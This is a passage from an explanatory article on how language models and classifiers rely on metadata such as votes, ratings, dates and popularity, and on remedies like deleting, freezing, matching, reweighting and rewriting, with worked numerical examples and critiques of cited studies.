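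The size of a difference mattered surprisingly little. Once one product was clearly cheaper, widening the price gap had only a modest further effect, though a shopper weighing costs against benefits would usually care whether a product costs 5% less or 50% less.

The human figures come from 30 people who each made 50 choices in the original trials. Only promotions had a statistically significant effect on their choices. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models were much more sensitive than people, and the gap is large for ratings. But weak responses don't show that people chose well, since someone who clicked at random would also show no effect. People also have different tastes, which can cancel out in an average, while a single model tends to apply the same preferences in every trial.

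Unlike a trained classifier, a language model can change how it uses metadata because of one sentence in the prompt. When the team told six of the models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of promotions nearly disappeared. When the team said the user valued them highly, the models followed the recommendations almost every time.

### When sensitivity is an error

A language model that responds to metadata may be using evidence reasonably. A product rated 4.8 is probably better than an identical-looking one rated 4.2, and a recent answer about software is more likely to cover the current version. Randomising the metadata makes it uninformative within an experiment, but the model has no way to detect this. The size of the effect alone therefore doesn't show that the model made a mistake.

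How much a model should respond to metadata depends on how reliable the metadata is. Suppose the text of an answer justifies 60% confidence that it is correct, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If 70% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect answers get high vote counts, seeing a high count multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, which raises the confidence to 78%. A model that jumps to 95% is treating the votes as if about 93% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect answers got high counts. If votes were unrelated to correctness, its confidence should stay at 60%.

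Jinadu and colleagues use a different standard. They count a changed recommendation as bias because the user asked for the most relevant paper and the model based its choice on prestige without saying so. The same change wouldn't count as bias if the user had asked for highly cited work. This standard is easy to apply, but it doesn't test whether citations would have helped the model find a better paper.

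One way to test whether metadata is useful for a task is to check it against known answers. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tried to predict which papers were cited in review articles. Adding citation counts or publication dates to a text-based ranking generally made the predictions worse, so a language model that favoured highly cited papers on that task would probably have been making a mistake. The result may not apply to other tasks, such as finding the most influential paper on a subject.

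Tests with a known correct answer can also show whether a model uses metadata too much or too little. Allouah and colleagues used otherwise identical listings, one of which was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated listing 29% of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. Yet in the randomised experiment, GPT-4.1 responded so strongly to ratings that an extra 0.1 stars made up for a 67% higher price. A model can therefore give ratings a lot of weight on average and still miss an obvious advantage, perhaps because of where the product appears on the page.

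When models judge correctness, the most useful design would attach the high vote count to the right answer in some trials and to the wrong answer in others. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used part of this approach in *BiasScope* to study biases in models that judge answers. They rewrote wrong answers to include features that might bias the judge, such as novelty, then measured the increase in its error rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 42% to 53%. They changed the text rather than the metadata, but the same measurement would work for votes.

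Suppose a model choosing between two answers is right 80% of the time when it is shown no votes, 90% when the correct answer has more votes, and 50% when the wrong answer has more. If votes favour the correct answer in 90% of pairs, showing them raises the model's accuracy to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. If they favour it in only 60%, accuracy falls to 74%. Showing votes helps this model only if they favour the correct answer in more than 75% of pairs. An experiment that always gave the wrong answer more votes would show a 30-point loss but not the possible benefit.

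Shortcuts are simpler to test for when the metadata is irrelevant. An arithmetic problem has the same answer in 1950 and 2025, so a date shouldn't affect which solution a model prefers. The short stories that Marioriyad and colleagues used come close to this, since a story's date gives little information about its quality, but Claude 3 Haiku's choices still shifted by 71 points towards the newer label. For the Reddit answers, some preference for 2025 may be reasonable, because a factual explanation from 1950 could be out of date.

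In other fields, the relevance of a date depends on the question. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) examines how language models answer questions about statutes, which change over time. The newest version of a statute is the right source for a question about current law, but it may be the wrong one for a question about a contract signed ten years ago. A test of recency bias in law would need both kinds of question.

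### Popularity absorbed in pretraining

A language model may favour popular things even when the prompt contains no counts, because they appeared more often in the text used to pretrain it. Hiding the votes on the invented forum would stop a model from following them, but it might still favour an answer that recommends a famous software library over one that recommends an obscure one. The library's name is part of the content, so an experimenter can't change how famous the library is without changing the answer.

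Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, studied this with multiple-choice questions, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. For each question, they made one version in which every wrong option was more popular than the correct one, and another in which every wrong option was less popular. They report a strong link between picking popular options and being wrong in the first version, but that link largely follows from making every wrong option more popular.

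Comparing accuracy between the two versions is more informative, but the results are mixed. On one set of questions, Llama 3 8B was right 45.5% of the time when the wrong options were more popular and 44.9% when they were less popular. Qwen2.5 7B scored 42.0% and 41.8%. Making the wrong options more popular didn't reduce either model's accuracy. The models may have picked popular wrong options more often in some cases and ruled them out more easily in others, since a famous person is often an implausible answer to a specific question.

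Newer models showed a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.7% with popular wrong options and 67.3% with unpopular ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.4% and 64.6%. These figures need some caution because the paper also reports that Claude picked an option from the more popular half 50.5% of the time when the wrong options were popular. The correct option was always the least popular in that version, so this rate shouldn't exceed Claude's error rate of 41.3%.

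Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, give more direct evidence of where a model's judgments of popularity come from. They studied OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public, and counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of that data. They then asked the models which of two names was more popular and turned the answers into a ranking.

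The larger model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.80 with frequency in the training data, slightly above the 0.76 for Wikipedia page views. For the rarest names, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.10, respectively. The model's popularity ranking therefore seems to reflect how often names appear in its training data, even where page views do not. But the team asked the model directly about popularity, so the study doesn't show that frequent names distort its answers to other questions.

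A preference learned in pretraining can be the opposite of the one a label produces. Models tend to favour an item with a newer date in the prompt, but *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that they often cite older papers than people do. For GPT-5.1, the gap was 2.8 years among citations that contrast one work with another. This may be because older papers have had more time to appear in other texts, including the training data.

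The age of the pages an AI search tool cites doesn't show how much the model relies on dates. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that the median page Claude cited was 5.1 months old, compared with 8.0 months for ChatGPT. Claude may have responded more strongly to dates, but its search system may also have found newer pages, or the newer pages may have answered the questions better.

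## Keeping, matching or removing the metadata

Developers who find that a classifier relies on votes can delete the vote count, freeze it at an earlier value, or compare only answers posted at about the same time. They can also change the mix of training examples, or train the model to do better on the group of answers where it performs worst. Each of these methods sacrifices accuracy or data, or takes extra work, and can leave some of the reliance in place, so it is sometimes better to keep the count.

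### Deleting the feature

Deletion is the easiest remedy. The developers drop the vote count and every column computed from it, then retrain. The new model can't use the count, so nobody can manipulate its predictions by buying votes.

After a metadata column is deleted, the text may still reveal what it contained. A popular answer may include "thanks for all the upvotes", and the software versions an answer mentions indicate roughly when it was written. Ordinary wording can also predict popularity. In *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock*, Hessel, Lee and Mimno (2017) found that models using only the words of a caption picked the more popular of two Reddit image posts 58% to 63% of the time. A text model can therefore partly reconstruct a popularity count it never receives. One check is to train a second model to predict the deleted count from the remaining inputs, then test whether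 the classifier's errors correlate with those predictions.

Deleting metadata can also make a model rely more on other shortcuts. Suppose content, votes and reputation are each +1 or −1 and agree on every training answer. The smallest-norm solution gives each a weight of 1/3. A poor answer with few votes from a famous author scores −1/3, so the model correctly labels it poor. If the developers delete votes, the other two weights rise to 1/2 and the same answer scores 0, a tie. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, observed this effect in a network that judged whether celebrities in photos were wearing lipstick. Removing hair colour made the network more sensitive to earrings.

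They also proved that deleting a feature can lower accuracy even when it adds no information beyond the content. In forum terms, suppose an answer's quality is 2 × correctness + 2 × clarity, and its votes are correctness + α × clarity. The only training answer has a correctness of 1 and a clarity of 0, so it has 1 vote and a quality of 2. Without votes, the smallest-norm model gives correctness a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 0. With votes, it gives correctness and votes a weight of 1 each. Since votes depend on clarity, this model in effect gives clarity a weight of α.

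The true weight of clarity is 2. If α is 1.5, the model with votes is off by 0.5 and the model without them by 2, so deleting votes increases the error. If readers dislike long explanations and α is −1, the model with votes is off by 3, so deleting them reduces the error. We can't tell from the training data which case applies, because clarity never varies in them.

In experiments with neural networks on photos, online comments and handwritten digits, removing the feature lowered average accuracy. The effect on individual groups ranged from a 7% loss to a 30% gain. Khani and Liang recovered the lost average accuracy with robust self-training, which uses unlabelled examples to transfer what the full model learned to a model without the feature. A forum has plenty of unlabelled answers, so its developers could try this, though the new model might inherit some of the full model's mistakes about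 votes.

### Freezing the value

Developers can instead keep the vote count from a fixed time after posting, such as 24 hours, and use it in both training and deployment. This removes votes the model could not have had when predicting, and gives every answer the same time to collect votes. In the earlier example, answer A led answer B by 20 votes to 12 because it was older. Four hours after posting, A had only 8 votes to B's 12.

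Freezing the vote count works only if the forum logs the time of each vote. The forum also has to wait 24 hours before it can use the model on a new answer. A shorter wait makes the count less informative. After one minute, nearly every answer has zero votes, so freezing the count then has about the same effect as deleting it.

Freezing the metadata fixes leakage, but a classifier can still use the metadata as a shortcut. A joke can collect plenty of votes in a day. Two answers of the same age may also have had very different exposure if one was posted on a busy afternoon and the other at four in the morning.

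### Comparing items posted close together

Matching controls for busy and quiet hours by comparing only items posted at about the same time. Hessel and colleagues used it to study what makes image posts popular in six Reddit communities, where timing mattered a lot. In "aww", a community for cute animals, posts made around 6 a.m. scored about 64 on average, compared with about 93 for those made an hour later.

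The team paired posts from the same community made within a set time of each other, which ranged from 30 seconds to two hours depending on how busy the community was. An algorithm chose pairs to keep the time gaps small. The winner needed at least 20 points more than the loser and at least twice its score, so that small random differences didn't decide the label. The team discarded posts with scores below 2. They had first considered dividing each post's score by the average for posts made within the same hour, but a single hit can raise that average and make the posts around it look bad, and small communities have too few posts in an hour for a stable average.

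To test whether the matching had worked, the researchers trained a small neural network on only the two posting times, split into minute, hour, weekday and year. If timing still predicted the winner, this network would have beaten chance.

| Community | Longest gap | Posting times only | Author features | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pics | 30 seconds | 50.2% | 55.3% | 62.7% |
| aww | 30 seconds | 50.2% | 56.3% | 67.1% |
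| cats | 15 minutes | 50.7% | 54.6% | 65.9% |
| MakeupAddiction | 60 minutes | 50.4% | 60.9% | 67.7% |
| FoodPorn | 120 minutes | 49.7% | 56.0% | 65.8% |
| RedditLaqueristas | 30 minutes | 50.6% | 68.4% | 66.4% |

Posting times were almost useless after matching, and picking the earlier post did little better, with accuracy of 48.6% to 51.7%. The author features covered how much people had posted, how they took part in discussions and how well their earlier posts had done, all measured at the time of the new post. Content predicted more accurately than these features in every community except RedditLaqueristas, where people share photos of painted nails and some members have a following.

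Content's lead was less consistent on 1,000 later pairs from each community. Content was still clearly ahead in four communities, but author features were ahead by less than a point in RedditLaqueristas and MakeupAddiction, which is effectively a tie with samples of that size.

The time-only baseline can't detect other differences in exposure. Two posts made 15 seconds apart may get different positions on the page because of a couple of early votes, and the team had no record of positions. People shown a small sample of pairs picked the winner 60% to 73% of the time, so content had some influence, but much of the outcome may have been luck.

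Matching also discards data. The pics community had about 2.5 million suitable image links but yielded only 44,000 pairs. Matching on author as well would have excluded at least 75% of the posts in pics, which came from deleted accounts or from people who had posted only once. On a forum, few threads have two answers posted within minutes of each other.

Matching leaves almost no link between posting order and the label, unlike the Stanford Human Preferences filter. The trained model scores each post individually, so it doesn't need pairs when in use, and a forum could use its scores to rank answers of any age.

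### Adding conflict cases

If votes agree with the label on 90% of training answers, developers can give the other 10% more weight. The cross-tabulation of 1,000 forum answers had 40 poor answers with many votes and 60 good ones with few. If each of the four groups gets a total weight of 250, each of those 40 answers counts 6.25 times, and votes alone predict the label no better than chance.

Giving conflict cases more weight also magnifies the effect of labelling errors. In the earlier example, 22% of the apparent conflict cases were mislabelled, so if those cases get half the total weight, the mislabelled ones account for about 11% of it. A flexible model can also memorise the answers to a few heavily weighted cases instead of learning to judge them. Even perfect balance doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore the metadata. Khani and Liang proved that a model can still use a feature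 that is independent of the label, and that removing the feature may then raise or lower the error.

Developers can make new conflict cases for votes without finding or writing any answers. They copy each training answer and give the copy a vote count drawn at random from other answers of about the same age. With equal numbers of good and poor answers, a random count agrees with the label half the time, so votes agree with the label on 70% of the combined set. The evidence that votes provide falls from 2.2 units of log-odds to about 0.85. More random copies would reduce it further, so developers can adjust how much the model relies on votes by changing the number of copies.

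*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) tested a similar idea on text, using noise to replace words that human readers had not marked as reasons for the label. In one test, accuracy fell by about 10% on data from the same source and rose by only 1.5% on data from elsewhere. That is worthwhile only if the classifier will mostly be used on data from elsewhere. Randomizing vote counts might reduce accuracy less, since it leaves the text intact.

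### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a large group can outweigh a small one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Each group combines one value of the suspect feature with one label, such as "many votes, poor". The method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

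In the earlier cross-tabulation, the vote follower has the lowest average error, but it gets every answer wrong in its worst groups. The content reader has the highest average error, but the same error rate in every group. Ordinary training would therefore favour the vote follower, while group DRO would favour the content reader.

Group DRO does little for a network that can memorise its training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. One of the team's tasks was to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training photos showed blond men. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented memorising, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. Average accuracy with this penalty was 93.5% for group DRO and 95.8% for ordinary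 training. Stopping training early also worked, but lowered average accuracy by up to 3 points.

Simple reweighting comes fairly close to group DRO. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) found that group DRO had 4 to 8 points higher worst-group accuracy on three benchmarks, but on CivilComments reweighting scored 72.0% and group DRO 70.0%. The method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) takes less compute because it refits only the final layer of a trained network, using a small balanced set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected more than this method but took longer to train. On one artificial dataset, group DRO fixed about half of the minority errors but made the model less accurate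 on the majority.

Group DRO requires a group label for each training example. For images, someone often has to label the background or hair colour by hand, but a forum already records its vote counts. The developers would still have to decide how many votes count as "many". Three bands of votes, three of age and two labels make 18 groups, and some may contain only a few answers.

There is also less reason to expect group DRO and similar techniques to help on tables of numbers. *When Shift Happens* (2025) cites benchmarks on real tabular data in which ordinary methods, such as boosted decision trees, matched or beat them. Developers whose model uses mostly counts and dates should first compare it with a well-tuned ordinary model.

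### Rewriting the text

Two recent projects used language models to remove shortcuts from social media data. Wan and colleagues, whose reversal test on rumours is in the first section, also created stronger shortcuts by having a language model rewrite posts. In one version, one class (true or false) used simple words and the other used complex words, and the test set reversed the pattern. Across 16 misinformation benchmarks, a BERT detector's average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 7.0%.

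Their remedy rewrites every item before both training and use, by paraphrasing it, summarising it or making its tone neutral. Paraphrasing raised BERT's accuracy on the word-choice test from 7.0% to 63.4%. Summarising worked best against a shortcut based on positive or negative tone, but it only raised accuracy from 9.1% to 40.0%. When the planted cue was too weak to matter much, rewriting lowered accuracy by a few points, perhaps because it sometimes changed whether an item was true.

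Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Bot Meets Shortcut*, did similar work on three collections of Twitter accounts. They linked the bot label to the sentiment, emotion, topic or values expressed in an account's tweets, then reversed the link in the test set. A language model rewrote tweets to change that one property and keep the rest. The team used the rewritten tweets in three ways:

- For each account, they chose the mix of original and rewritten tweets that best balanced the property.
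- Across the dataset, they used rewritten tweets for about half of the accounts in each class.
- They retrained the text encoder on more than 200,000 pairs of original and rewritten tweets, so that it would represent both versions similarly.

The average relative improvement was 56%, but relative gains can look large when the starting accuracy is very low. On TwiBot-20, the sentiment shortcut cut accuracy on the reversed test from 68.2% to 5.1%. The best remedy raised it to 41.5%, a relative gain of 715% but still below chance. On Cresci-2017, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 69.0%, compared with 88.4% for a model trained without the shortcut. On Cresci-2015, retraining the encoder made the effect of the values shortcut slightly worse.

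Both projects targeted shortcuts in text. Rewriting a post doesn't change its vote count or date, so a classifier that relies on those numbers would still rely on them. Developers can change the numbers directly, as with the random vote counts, without a language model. This also leaves the answer unchanged, whereas a paraphrase might introduce an error.

Rewriting the text may still be useful after the metadata is deleted, to remove phrases such as "thanks for all the upvotes". A summary that dropped version numbers would hide an answer's date but could also remove the detail that makes the answer correct.

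### The case for keeping metadata

All these remedies assume that the link between metadata and label is a problem, but Hirwa, Dahunsi and colleagues (2026) argue that account statistics are among the most useful evidence available. In *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration*, they trained boosted decision trees on 30,000 accounts from TwiBot-22, a large collection of Twitter users. The trees reached 71.6% accuracy and an AUC of 0.756 with statistics such as follower counts, posting frequency and account age. Adding tweets and profile pictures raised accuracy to 72.0% and left the AUC unchanged.

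The comparison probably understates what content can do. The team used general-purpose text and image encoders without training them for the task, and averaged their outputs. They also report no model trained on content alone, so the results can't show whether content duplicates the metadata or this model failed to use the content.

The team describes its subsample as balanced, but the F1 scores of about 0.78 for bots and 0.60 for humans give the reported weighted average of 0.72 only if about two thirds of the test accounts were bots. Labelling every account a bot would then be about 67% accurate. The same figures imply that the metadata model caught roughly 75% of the bots and wrongly flagged about 36% of the humans. In the full collection, 86% of accounts are human, so among 1,000 accounts with that mix the model would flag about 105 bots and 310 humans. A stricter threshold would reduce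 the false alarms but miss more bots.

Hirwa and colleagues also argue that account statistics are hard to manipulate together at scale. This is plausible, since a new account can't acquire a long history overnight. But they didn't test it, and a manipulator could buy an old account instead. A single collection also can't show whether the pattern lasts, and the simple count-based detectors that Hays and colleagues tested mostly failed on other collections.

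Older work gives similar reasons both to keep metadata and to be wary of it. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) found that account metadata was the best single class of features for detecting Twitter bots, although content also had an AUC above 0.9. Their full model's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85 on newer accounts. Retraining on old and new accounts together gave an AUC of 0.94, but the test data also mixed old and new accounts, so this doesn't show that performance on the new ones fully recovered. The older bots came from the same decoy accounts as caverlee-2011, where creation date nearly determined the label, so the original 0.95 may have been too high.

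*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) provides a broader argument for keeping metadata. On 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, it compared models that used every available feature with models restricted to features that cause the outcome. The models with every feature were more accurate on every task, both on familiar data and in new settings. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the extra features helped because many of them were stable across those settings, while some of the causal ones were not. Both papers give a reason not to delete a feature merely because it doesn't cause the label, but neither shows that votes would be stable from one forum to the next.

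Cao, Nguyen and Zafarani (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, tried to detect fake news from an article's title or its author's name alone. They report losing approximately 10% of accuracy compared with the full text, but their results show larger losses. On one dataset, accuracy was 95.6% with the full text, 82.3% with the title and 77.0% with the author. On the other, it was 97.6% with the full text and 85.2% with the title. Titles count as content here, so only the author result shows how well metadata can replace content. Labelling every article true would have been about 65% accurate on the first dataset's test set, so the author's name helped, but much less than the full text did.

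### Deciding what to keep

Developers can put four questions to each metadata feature, in this order:

1. **Does the value exist when the model has to predict?** If not, freeze it at a moment when it does, or delete it.
2. **Should its link to the label hold wherever the model will be used?** If there is no reason to think so, leave it out, or weaken it with random copies.
3. **Who can change it, and at what cost?** If the people the model judges can cheaply change the value, treat its accuracy on old data as an upper limit.
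4. **How much accuracy is lost without it on shifted data?** Train the model with and without the feature, and test both on later items and on items from another source.

The final vote count fails the first question for the forum's answer model, because a new answer doesn't have one. The developers could instead use the count 24 hours after posting. Every answer would then have had the same time to collect votes, so the model would no longer need the age column, which had no independent link to correctness. The developers would also have to replace each author's current reputation with its value at the time of posting.

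On the second question, votes may be reliable on the original forum but not on one where people vote for jokes, and reputation earned on one site may mean little on another. On the third, an author could open extra accounts to upvote their own answer, so the forum might count only votes from established members.

The fourth question needs numbers. In the cross-tabulation, the model that used votes and content was right on 96% of answers where votes and label agreed and on 30% of conflict cases, while the content reader was right on 85% of both. If votes agree with the label on a share $p$ of answers, the first model's accuracy is

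$$0.96p + 0.30(1 - p).$$

On the original forum, where $p$ is 0.9, this gives an accuracy of 89.4%, so removing votes would lower accuracy by 4.4 points. On a second forum, where $p$ is 0.6, it gives 69.6%, and removing votes would raise accuracy by about 15 points. The models with and without votes are equally accurate when $p$ is about 0.83.

If the 24-hour count is as reliable as the final one, the developers should keep it for older answers on their own forum, and use the content-only model for new answers and for the second forum. They would also need to check $p$ from time to time, because the voters may change. With expert labels on 200 recent answers, they could estimate $p$ to within about 4 points, which is enough to distinguish 0.90 from 0.83.
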